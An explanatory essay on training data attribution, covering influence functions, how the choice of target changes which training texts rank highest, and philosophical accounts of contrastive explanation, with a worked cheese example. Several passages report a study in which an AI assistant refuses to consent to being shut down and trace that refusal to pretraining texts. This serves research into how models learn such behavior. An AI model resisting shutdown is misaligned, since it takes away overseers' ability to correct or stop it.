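# Choosing what behavior to explain when tracing model outputs back to training data

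## How a model's behavior is turned into a number that can be traced to training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. When a language model answers a question wrongly or asks not to be switched off, for example, researchers may want to know which texts in its training data made that output more likely. They use the estimates to debug models and find mislabeled or harmful data, and some hope to use them to pay the texts' owners.

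To trace a behavior back to training data, a researcher first has to express it as a number computed from the model, called the target. If the model gave a false answer, for instance, the target could be the probability of that answer. The researcher can then estimate how the target depends on each training example. One behavior usually allows several reasonable targets, such as the probability of the whole response, the probability of a few words in it, the margin between the scores of two outputs, or an average over many prompts. The training examples ranked as most influential can differ depending on the target.

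### Training examples, losses and gradients

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Large models have billions of parameters.

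A training example is a piece of text that developers use to set a model's parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, it is a stretch of a web page or a book. In later fine-tuning, it is often a prompt paired with the response the developers want. At each position in the text, the training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.44 gives 0.82, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is highest when the model assigned the actual next token a very low probability.

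Logarithms also make long texts easier to work with, because they turn products into sums. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 + (−1.61) = −2.30. A log-probability is never above zero, and it rises toward zero as the text becomes more probable.

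The gradient of a quantity that depends smoothly on the model's parameters is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the quantity rises when that parameter increases slightly. As a vector in parameter space, the gradient points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest. Training consists of many small steps against the gradient of the loss. The loss is the negative log-probability of the training text, so each step makes that text more probable.

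Attribution is possible because a model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every text. A training step that makes one sentence more probable also raises or lowers the probability of other sentences, including ones that appear nowhere in the training data.

### More weight, or none

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions, an old tool from robust statistics, into modern machine learning to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but that takes one full training run per example. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a post introducing the AI company Anthropic's own work on the subject, calls repeated retraining prohibitively expensive.

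The way around this is to treat an example's presence as a matter of degree. In ordinary training each of n examples counts for 1/n of the average loss. Let one example count for a small extra amount, ε. Setting ε to 1/n is the same as adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/n removes the example altogether. An influence function does neither of these things in full. It gives the rate at which the trained model changes as ε moves away from zero, and researchers extend that rate in a straight line to estimate the effect of a whole copy. On a straight line, adding and removing are mirror images, so one calculation covers both. (For neural networks the question it answers is more local than the one retraining answers.)

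The result is an influence score, the estimated change in the target when one training example gets slightly more weight. A positive score means the example raises the target.

All of this requires a target that changes smoothly with the parameters, which rules out some obvious candidates. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences teach a model grammar. They built their target from the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair, which changes smoothly with the parameters. The natural measure was accuracy, or how often the model assigns more probability to the grammatical sentence. But each pair is scored as either right or wrong, so the score stays flat as the parameters change and then jumps, and its gradient is zero or undefined.

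The literature has no settled name for the target, the number that is traced to training data. Dai and colleagues call it the "attribution objective", and *Concept Influence* (2026) calls it the "behavior of interest". In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) call it the "model output function" and note that the appropriate one depends on the setting under study. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier work used the loss on a single query, and they do the same. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), who experimented on models of up to 52 billion parameters, used the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. In one of their queries, the prompt asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the completion is a refusal several sentences long. The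 target is the log-probability of the whole refusal.

### The influence function

The formula has three factors and a minus sign:

score = −(target gradient)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the training loss)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost term is the gradient of the training loss on the example whose influence we are measuring, and it points in the direction that makes that example less probable. The minus sign reverses that direction, because giving an example more weight in training moves the parameters toward making it more probable.

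H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Ideal training ends at a minimum of this loss, where its gradient is zero. Giving one example extra weight adds a small push, and the parameters move until the gradient of the average loss balances it. They move less in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Multiplying the push by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, gives the resulting movement. For example, if the push has strength 1 in each of two directions, and the curvature is 10 in one and 0.5 in the other, the parameters move 0.1 in the first and 2 in the second. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other training points, since the rest of the data produces the curvature that limits the movement.

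The target gradient then converts the parameters' movement into a change in the target. The raised ᵀ indicates a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so (2, 1) and (1, 3) give 2 + 3 = 5. The product is large and positive when the parameters move in the direction that raises the target, and negative when they move against it. When the movement is at right angles to the target gradient, the product is zero, and the example has no estimated influence however far it moved the parameters.

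Koh and Liang also showed that leaving out H⁻¹ can make harmful training images appear helpful. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of the training images on one test image of a 7. Every training image of a 7 appeared helpful when they left out H⁻¹, but including it showed that many were harmful because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the classifier less likely to label it a 7.

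H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a large language model it is too large to write out. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a structured approximation, called EK-FAC, that takes little compute to invert. The accuracy of such estimates is a separate question from what quantity they estimate.

Sign conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing their scores. Koh and Liang trace the loss on a test example, so a training example that helps the prediction gets a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues flip the sign to make helpful examples positive, and Park and colleagues write the formula without a minus sign. When the target is a log-probability and the formula includes the minus sign, a positive score means that the training example makes the traced output more probable.

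### What the choice of target can change

The target enters the formula only through its gradient. H depends on the model and the whole training set, and the gradient of the training loss depends on the model and the example being scored, so neither changes when a researcher picks a different target. If two targets have the same gradient, each training example gets the same score under both, even if a person would describe the targets quite differently. In practice, it matters more that two targets that sound like the same behavior can have different gradients, which can produce different rankings of the examples.

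Grosse and colleagues used this structure to save computation. They multiply the target gradient by the inverse curvature once, store the result, and take its dot product with the gradient of each candidate training text. Computing those training gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, but they are the same for every target, so dozens of targets can share one pass through the data. Adding a second target to that pass takes little compute by comparison, so saving compute is rarely a good reason to settle on one target without looking at another.

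Some changes of target do not affect the ranking of training examples. For example, tracing a response's probability instead of its log-probability multiplies every score by the same positive number, because the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm times the probability itself. The ranking is also unchanged if the target is replaced by any other smooth, increasing function of it.

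Sums and differences behave just as simply. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the dot product respects addition, so for any two targets f and g:

influence on (f + g) = influence on f + influence on g

influence on (f − g) = influence on f − influence on g

The score is linear in the target. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so an example's influence on the response is the sum of its influences on those tokens. An example can therefore score high on a long answer through many small contributions from ordinary words. Linearity also lets a researcher use the same formula to ask what favored one output over another. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract an example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one. With the formula above, this gives the same number as tracing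 the difference of the two log-probabilities directly.

The linearity rule can fail when researchers adjust the scores, as many do. Some training texts have very large gradients and would otherwise rank near the top for almost any target. Dai and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by a measure of the size of the training gradient. This preserves linearity because the divisor for a given training text is the same for every target. Sindlinger and colleagues also divide by the length of the target gradient, which turns the score into a cosine, which measures only direction. The correct and incorrect sentences then each have their own divisor, so subtracting one cosine from the other matches the score for the difference, up to a common scale, only if the two target gradients have about the same length.

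### Gradient dot products and word overlap

Two simpler tools are very common in this literature. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, TracIn, which does not need H. TracIn takes the dot product of the training example's loss gradient with the loss gradient of the text under study at several saved stages of training, weights each product by the size of the training steps, and adds them up. In practice, researchers often use only the last saved stage, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) observes, which gives the second tool, a plain gradient dot product. A positive product means that a training step on the example would lower the loss on the text under study, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

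BM25, a ranking method from search engines, ranks training texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Because it doesn't use the model, researchers include it as a baseline that any attribution method should beat.

Attribution methods often do not beat BM25, and the cheese example below comes from one attempt to find out why. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) first ran an older test of finding the training records that support a fact. For a model with one billion parameters, BM25 placed 78 percent of the supporting records among its top 50, while the best gradient method placed 23 percent. They suspected that the test was at fault, because its supporting records tended to share their wording with the queries. So they built a new test from false records. They chose a set of names and other terms,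 found the training records that had each term as the answer, replaced it with a wrong answer in half of those records, and trained models on the result.

One of these records begins "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" and ends with "Canada", though caciocavallo is an Italian cheese. Training on such falsehoods raised the planted type of wrong answer from 2 percent to 44 percent of responses on held-out questions in a model with eight billion parameters. A model trained this way might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, and the task is to find the records responsible, which may share few words with the question. On this test, with the same one-billion-parameter model as before, BM25 found 31 percent of the records in its top 50 and the best gradient method found 50 percent.

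### A cheese from Canada

A small invented example helps show the role of the target. Someone asks a model where caciocavallo comes from, and it answers, "Caciocavallo was created in Canada." The cheese actually comes from Italy. All the numbers that follow are made up.

Suppose that only three directions in parameter space matter. Moving along the first makes sentences of the form "something was created in something" more probable. Moving along the second makes the answer more likely to be the name of a country, whichever country it is. The third links this cheese to Canada rather than Italy. This is a drastic simplification, since a real model has billions of unlabeled directions, but the arithmetic is the same.

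Three texts in the training data may have influenced the model's behavior. Each entry in the gradient of a text's log-probability gives the direction and strength with which training on that text pushes one parameter.

| Training text | Log-probability gradient |
|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | (3, 0, 0) |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | (1, 2, 0) |
| C, a false record about this cheese | (1, 1, 1) |

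Text A could be "Basketball was created in 1891". It has the same sentence form as the model's answer but has nothing to do with cheese or countries, so it pushes the model only along the first direction. Text B pairs foods with countries but does not mention caciocavallo. It pushes the model a little toward the sentence form and more toward naming a country. Text C is the kind of record that Jiao and colleagues planted. It pushes the model along all three directions, and it is the only text that pushes the model to connect this cheese with Canada.

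To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores curvature, as the plain gradient dot product does. It also drops the formula's minus sign, because these are gradients of log-probabilities, not losses. Each influence score is then the dot product of the target gradient with one of the rows above.

Whether C ranks first depends on the target gradient. Most people would point to C as the source of the error, but its gradient is the shortest of the three, with a length of about 1.7 against 3 for A, and two of that gradient's three entries are unrelated to the mistake.

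## Why an explanation depends on what the event is compared with

People who blame text C for the cheese error are explaining why the model said Canada rather than Italy. Someone with a different question about the same sentence would look at a different text. If they wondered why the model named a country rather than a year, they would look at text B, the list of foods with their countries. If they wondered why it wrote "was created in" rather than "comes from", they would look at sentences like text A, the one about basketball.

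Philosophers have studied how explanations depend on comparisons since at least the 1970s. Some think that only explanations depend on a comparison, while others think that causation does too. The disagreement matters for attribution because, if causation depends on a comparison, the claim "this training example caused this output" is incomplete without one.

### Why-questions and their alternatives

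Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he, rather than someone else, ate it. If the stress is on "apple", the question is why he chose that fruit over the others in the garden. If it is on "eat", the question is why he ate the apple instead of, say, handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but a poor answer to why he chose the apple over other fruit.

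The same wording can express different why-questions, so van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has three parts, not all of which appear in its wording. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation fixes the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or a preceding event. The question arises only if people take the topic to be true and the other members of the contrast class to be false. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul is ill if both are ill.

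Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers do not, his untreated syphilis explains it. But if every member of his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, it cannot explain why he has paresis and the other members do not, and there may be no other explanation.

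Van Fraassen also sketches a way to grade answers, though he is less confident in it. A good answer shifts probability toward the topic and away from its rivals. It can do this by raising the topic's probability while lowering theirs, or just by lowering the probability of a close rival. By this standard, a training text that made the model less likely to say "Italy" could help explain why it said "Canada", even if it did not make "Canada" more likely.

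The grading has to be based on a change in probability. Van Fraassen rejects an earlier proposal that based it only on how probable the alternatives are once the answer is known. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so under that proposal the vitamin would explain the recovery even if it had no effect. Influence scores avoid this mistake because they estimate how much the target would change.

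The relevance relation has drawn the most criticism. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987) argue that if context can supply any relation, anything can explain anything. They add that if van Fraassen restricts the relations, he has to accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies. The objection does not apply to the contrast class, and it is weak in attribution, where the relation of interest is already causal.

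### Lipton's Difference Condition

Van Fraassen's account leaves open what a cause must be like to explain one thing rather than another. Peter Lipton discusses this in *Making a Difference*, using the example of a famine in India. A peasant explains the famine by the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton suggests that they are asking different questions about the same event. The drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the failure to build up reserves may explain why India, rather than other countries, has a famine.

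Lipton calls the thing that did not happen the foil. Under his Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires naming a causal difference between P and not-Q, where not-Q is the foil's failure to occur. That difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...". If P is this year's famine and not-Q is the lack of famine last year, this year's drought meets the condition as long as last year had no drought. If last year was just as dry, the drought is still a cause of the famine, but it does not explain why there was a famine this year and not last year.

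Lipton arrived at the condition partly by criticizing a looser one from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis required a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. In his example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. His wish to see good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton then supposes that Oxford had also invited him. The Monash invitation still meets Lewis's condition, since it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford.

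Training data can easily contain the equivalent of two invitations, such as the false record about caciocavallo and an equally prominent true record that names Italy. By the Difference Condition, the false record alone would not explain why the model said Canada rather than Italy, because "Italy" had a corresponding record. Yet deleting the false record would still shift the model toward "Italy", so an influence score that measured the model's preference between the two answers would remain high. Lipton's condition requires a difference between two actual histories, whereas the score estimates what would happen if the data changed. The score is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to repair the model.

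Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. In particular, he leaves open how to handle several causal differences when some work against each other. This is normal in a large training set, where many texts make one answer more likely and many others make a different answer more likely. Signed scores at least offer a way to weigh these opposing effects.

He is more definite that people use foils to narrow the possibilities. If Johnson had lost a race that he in fact won, many earlier things might have been different, in his own training or in the other runners'. Naming a foil, such as a win for Christie, rules some of these out. When the foil is a second actual case, such as another country in the same year, everything the two cases share also stays fixed, including similarities the questioner does not know about.

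Comparing the event with an alternative helps with repairs. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally filters out these shared causes. Text A is one of these shared causes. Deleting enough sentences like it would make the cheese error rarer, but only by making the model worse at producing sentences of that form.

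### Alternatives inside causal claims

Lipton's account does not require causation itself to involve a foil. The drought and the missing reserves can both be causes of the famine, and people choose between them according to their question. Other philosophers have built the comparison into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a version inspired by van Fraassen, in which causal claims have the form "c causes e rather than e*", where e is the effect and e* is an alternative to it.

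Jonathan Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2013), adds an alternative to the cause as well. A causal claim then has four places:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

The events c and e happened, while c* and e* are specific events that could have happened instead. As a rough test, the claim is true if e* would have occurred if c* had occurred.

Schaffer illustrates this with a railway switch that has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly.

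| Causal claim | Had the alternative setting been chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than broken caused a slow arrival rather than a derailment | The train derails | True |
| Local rather than express caused a slow arrival rather than a swift one | The train arrives swiftly | True |
| Local rather than express caused a slow arrival rather than a derailment | The train arrives swiftly | False |

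Whether the setting of the switch caused the arrival depends on the alternatives they are compared with, even though there was only one setting and one arrival. Schaffer thinks that when a speaker says only that the setting caused the arrival, the alternatives have to come from the conversation. He concedes that nobody has a general procedure for working out which alternatives those are.

Robert Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, replaces the single alternatives to the cause c and the effect e with sets, C* and E*. A causal claim then has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". He finds that causation is well defined only when the case is uniform, which means that either every alternative in C* is linked in the right way to alternatives in E*, or none is. In the railway switch example, if C* contains both "broken" and "express" and E* contains only a derailment,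 the case is not uniform, because only one of the two settings leads to a derailment. Whether the local setting caused the passengers to arrive rather than derail then has no defined answer until someone removes one of those settings from C*.

Likewise, some alternatives to a training record may lead to the foil while others don't. If the foil is "Italy", a corrected record might have led the model to say "Italy", while a record naming France might have led it to say "France".

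Alternatives can also make causes too easy to find. In an example from the talk *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a man eats a full English breakfast and later gives a lecture. Nobody would normally say that the breakfast caused the lecture. But if he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, there would have been no lecture, so eating the breakfast rather than the porridge caused the lecture. A contrastive theory therefore needs some account of which alternatives are admissible. The talk concludes that context determines them and that, once the context is fixed, stating the contrast is redundant. That may be true in conversation, but a program that computes influence scores has no such context, so any foil has to be included in the target.

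### Is a causal claim about a training example incomplete?

From these accounts one can build an argument that "this training example caused this output" is incomplete. It has four premises:

1. A why-question about an output asks why the model produced it rather than something else, and different alternatives can call for different training examples as the answer.
2. Whether the example caused the output depends on the alternative to the output.
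3. Whether the example caused the output also depends on the alternative to the example, such as its absence or a corrected version.
4. If the truth of a claim depends on something that the speaker has not specified, the claim is incomplete.

It follows that the claim is incomplete until someone fills in both alternatives.

The premise about why-questions is the best supported. Van Fraassen's definition of a direct answer to "Why P rather than Q?" requires P to be true, the alternatives in the contrast class to be false, and the stated reason to be true. It also requires the reason to be relevant to P with respect to that contrast class. One might object that the premise needs no special theory because the question may just be a request to explain the conjunction "P and not Q", but that conjunction does not include the relevance requirement.

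The objection fails most clearly when the alternatives exclude each other, as competing answers to one question do. If the model's answer can't be both "Canada" and something else, then "Canada and not Italy" and "Canada and not 1891" are both equivalent to "Canada". Reading the contrast as a conjunction would therefore treat "Why Canada rather than Italy?" and "Why Canada rather than 1891?" as the same question, although they have different answers. Lipton makes a similar point against the idea that one first explains the event and then notes that it ruled out the foil. If high altitude suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie, it can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams.

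The same problem would appear in the calculation. If a researcher used the probability that the model answers "Canada" and does not answer "Italy" as the target, it would equal the probability that the model answers "Canada".

The conjunction adds information when the fact and the foil are compatible, for example when one model says Canada and another, trained on different data, says Italy. Even then, one could explain each model's answer separately without finding where the two training histories differ, which is what a contrastive explanation has to identify.

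### The invariantist reply

*A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) argues for invariantism, the view that "c causes e" has the same truth conditions in every conversation, whatever alternatives people have in mind. In this version, the claim is true if both events happened and some relevant change to c would have led to a significantly different outcome. Removing c altogether always counts as a relevant change, as do intermediate changes, such as a smaller dose of poison, and changes that some norm favors. On this view, a gardener's failure to water the flowers can cause them to wilt, but the Queen's cannot, because gardeners are supposed to water flowers and the Queen is not.

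Montminy and Russo agree that people cite different causes in different conversations. Forest rangers blame a fire on lightning and would not mention oxygen. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, visitors from Venus would blame the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. Montminy and Russo hold that oxygen was a cause of the fire in both cases, and that the rangers ignore it because they already take it for granted.

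Schaffer anticipated this reply. He argues that if citing oxygen were only irrelevant, it would sound like a pointless truth. People may tire of a man who keeps announcing that the Earth is round, but they don't contradict him. The rangers, however, would deny that oxygen caused the fire. Montminy and Russo answer that the rangers would be denying that oxygen was *the* cause, and would probably agree, if asked, that it was *a* cause. This seems right about the fire, and it weakens the case for thinking that the rangers and the Venusians disagree about what caused it.

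Montminy and Russo also show that some supposed evidence for contrastive causation changes the facts of the case along with the conversation. In a puzzle from Christopher Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), a captain yells "Fire!", his assistant shoots, and the victim hears the order, ducks and survives. The puzzle is whether the yell caused the survival. Northcott gets a clear "no" by adding that the crowd was about to carry the victim out of range anyway, and a clear "yes" by adding that the captain was about to give a silent signal instead of yelling. The two versions describe different events with different causal structures, so an invariantist can accept both answers. A fair test has to hold the facts fixed and change only the alternatives under discussion.

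The premise about alternatives to the output does better on such a test than one might expect. Suppose the tennis player John McEnroe tenses up and serves awkwardly. It sounds right to say that the tension caused him to serve awkwardly, but wrong to say that it caused him to serve. Schaffer's explanation is that the first sentence compares an awkward serve with a graceful one, while the second compares serving with standing still. Montminy and Russo reply that "his serve" and "his awkward serve" name one event, so the tension must cause both or neither. They think whether it caused the serve is a borderline case.

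However, they turn to features of the event to explain why one sentence still sounds better. The tension was relevant to why the serve was awkward, but not to why there was a serve. They therefore need a distinction much like Schaffer's, although they do not make it part of the causal relation. For a model's output, the corresponding distinction is between a training text that affected which country the model named and one that affected whether it produced a sentence of that form.

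The premise about alternatives to the cause is harder to defend in the following case. An assassin considers putting 10 milligrams of poison into a victim's coffee but puts in 5, and either dose would have been fatal. Suppose people are discussing only the larger dose as an alternative, while wishing the victim had survived. Schaffer's account then implies that it is true to say that putting 5 milligrams into the coffee was not a cause of the death, but nobody would say that.

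Schaffer could answer that listeners naturally think of coffee without poison. But then the alternatives under discussion do not settle what the sentence means, and his theory loses much of its appeal. The case does not count against claims that state their alternatives. Montminy and Russo themselves accept that 5 milligrams rather than 10 did not cause the victim to die rather than survive. The dispute is over what the sentence means when nobody has stated alternatives.

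If they are right about the plain sentence, it is complete. It means that some relevant change to the training example would have made a significant difference to the output, which is either true or false except in borderline cases. But it is nearly useless for attribution, because in a large training set almost any text may shift the probability of an output slightly, while removing a single text will rarely change what the model writes.

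Almost everything then depends on what counts as "significantly different". Montminy and Russo need the phrase to exclude trivial influences, such as the pull of a distant planet on a rock that shatters a bottle. But the phrase does not help a researcher decide which of a million small influences to examine first.

### What remains if causation is not contrastive

Explanations depend on a foil even if causation relates only two events, without any alternatives. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and he distinguished plain from contrastive why-questions. Text A can therefore be among the causes of the model's answer, as oxygen is among the causes of a fire, without explaining why the model said Canada rather than Italy. The two-event view rules out only the stronger claim that changing the foil can change whether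 text A is a cause.

Whatever "cause" means, researchers still have to specify a change to the data and a quantity to measure. Removing the false record can have a different effect from correcting it. Likewise, a text can raise the model's preference for "Canada" over "Italy" while lowering the log-probability of its whole answer, or do the reverse. Two researchers could therefore agree about what caused what and still get different rankings because they measured different quantities.

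A target can be well defined without specifying a particular alternative output. For example, the log-probability of the model's whole answer in effect compares that answer with everything else the model might have written. If the answer has probability p, the odds in its favor are p/(1 − p), which rise whenever p rises. Tracing the log-odds therefore ranks the training examples exactly as tracing the log-probability does.

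Lipton considers comparing an event with its not happening ("Why E rather than not-E?") and finds the question too indeterminate, because an event can fail to happen in many ways. Instead of writing "Caciocavallo was created in Canada", the model could have named Italy, given a year, written "made" instead of "created", or declined to answer. The log-probability of the whole sentence does not distinguish between these alternatives, although only naming Italy would have corrected the mistake.

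## The whole response as the target

Researchers most often trace the log-probability of the whole response. This target requires no foil and no judgment about which words matter, and training programs already compute its negative as the loss. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and the prompt serves only as context. When Grosse and colleagues traced the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", only the tokens of "George Washington" counted toward the target.

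In the cheese example, the target is the log-probability of "Caciocavallo was created in Canada", given the question. Suppose its gradient is (4, 2, 1). The entry for sentence form is the largest because most of the words carry the form, while a single word names the country. The influence scores are then:

| Training text | From sentence form | From naming a country | From linking this cheese to Canada | Influence score |
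|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| C, a false record about this cheese | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The sentence about basketball ranks first and the false record ranks last. This order is arithmetically correct, since a little more weight on text A would raise the probability of this exact sentence more than the same extra weight on text C would. But only 1 of C's 7 points comes from the direction that separates Canada from Italy.

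### Long answers, short answers and ordinary words

The terms of the sum do not all contribute equally to the gradient. A word that the model already predicts with near certainty adds little, because its log-probability has almost no room to rise. Ordinary phrases such as "was created in" or "comes from" add more where other wordings were also likely, and long responses contain many such places. In the five-sentence refusal that Grosse and colleagues traced, only one sentence is about not consenting to the shutdown. The others are about such things as enjoying life and wanting to keep learning.

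Some researchers average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them up. For a single response, this doesn't change the ranking of training examples, because it divides every example's score by the number of tokens in the response. It matters when they compare or combine responses. If they add up the log-probabilities of a 200-token answer and a 5-token answer, the long answer will usually dominate the total. If they average within each answer first, one token of the short answer counts as much as 40 tokens of the long one.

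The same choice arises in training programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two training runs that differ only in how the program averages the loss. One model drifts toward concise answers and the other learns to ramble.

In attribution, averaging the training loss favors short training examples. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing fine-tuning data that compares the gradient of each candidate example with the gradients of a few examples of a target task, and keeps the 5 percent of candidates that match best. When the gradients were compared using plain dot products, the examples chosen for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, averaged 11 tokens, against 105 for a random selection. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, a model trained on examples chosen this way scored 37.4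 percent, compared with 38.9 percent when trained on random data.

One reason is that the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when many are averaged, so long examples have small gradients. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) adds that short answers have a higher average loss. A few low-probability tokens weigh heavily in a short answer's average, and a model that has mostly seen longer answers gives a low probability to the answer ending so soon.

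Xia and colleagues therefore switched to cosines, which ignore the size of the gradients, and the BBH score rose to 41.5 percent. In the cheese example, dividing each score by the length of the training text's gradient gives 4.00 for A, 3.58 for B and 4.04 for C. C now narrowly ranks first, so part of A's lead came from its long gradient. But four-sevenths of C's score still comes from the sentence form.

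Length can still matter when influence is measured with cosine similarity. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) used this measure to score training examples for seven target tasks. Across six of the seven tasks, longer answers went with lower average influence, with a correlation of −0.77. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest influence, but a model trained on the highest-scoring data was about as accurate on MMLU as one trained on random data. Among individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.08, so length may stand in for some other difference between the tasks, such as answer style.

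### One string, many ways to say it

The whole-response target is the probability of one exact string of tokens. If the response is "Caciocavallo was created in Canada", the target doesn't include the probability of "Caciocavallo comes from Canada", which contains the same mistake. Suppose a training text raises the probability of the "created" sentence from 10 to 15 percent and lowers that of the "comes from" sentence from 15 to 10 percent. The text gets a positive score, although the model makes the mistake as often as before.

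The target also does not explain why the model gave this response on this occasion. If the response has a probability of 5 percent, the training data can explain why the probability is 5 percent rather than 1 percent, but the response came up this time because of random sampling. This distinction matters more for long responses, because any exact wording is usually very improbable. A response of sixty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a billion billion. No training text makes that exact response likely, though the data may well make it likely that the model will refuse in some form.

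Training also involves chance. The starting parameters and the grouping of examples into batches are random, so the same dataset can yield different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how the data affect the distribution of a target over many training runs. They identify examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

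The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated the influence scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained. They say their results concern how a response entered the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### From shared words to shared themes

For each query, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million stretches of pretraining text. Their 2023 study used models that are now old, but it remains the best-known demonstration of what targeting the whole response can reveal.

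When the target was the shutdown refusal and the model had 810 million parameters, the top twenty texts all shared short runs of tokens with the query but otherwise had little to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that were used to "existing" under their own authority. In another, a commentator argued that an Israeli government had no right to "continue existing".

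For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the refusal but had related themes. The first was a passage from a novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in the desert meets a snake.

The researchers then translated the query into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the top English texts influenced the translations. In the smallest model, the texts had almost no influence. In the largest, according to Roger Grosse's talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, they influenced the translations as much as the English original. Shared wording cannot explain this result. The target was defined the same way for every model, so the difference came from how the models had learned to produce the words.

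There are two reasons to be cautious about the themes. First, Grosse and colleagues set aside texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, and usually displayed the top text that remained. This filtering may make the displayed results look more thematic than the full ranking, and they did not know whether the discarded texts reflected real influence or an error in the method. Second, the themes fit the longest parts of the response. A story about clinging to life may have made "I enjoy living and learning" more probable without making the refusal much more probable.

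Each text's contribution was small as well. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a text would raise the log-probability of the whole response by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text reached 1 for any of the eight queries the researchers plotted. They concluded that many texts together had taught the model these responses.

### The same fact in the opposite order

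A text can state the same fact as a response and still have almost no influence on it. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential texts for the George Washington query always mentioned the first president before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much made-up training sentences influenced the name, given the words before it.

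Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, to no more than that of the name "Zorald Pfaff" without any mention of a presidency, so the model had apparently learned nothing about the relation between the two. Translation showed the same pattern. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Putting the Mandarin first reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

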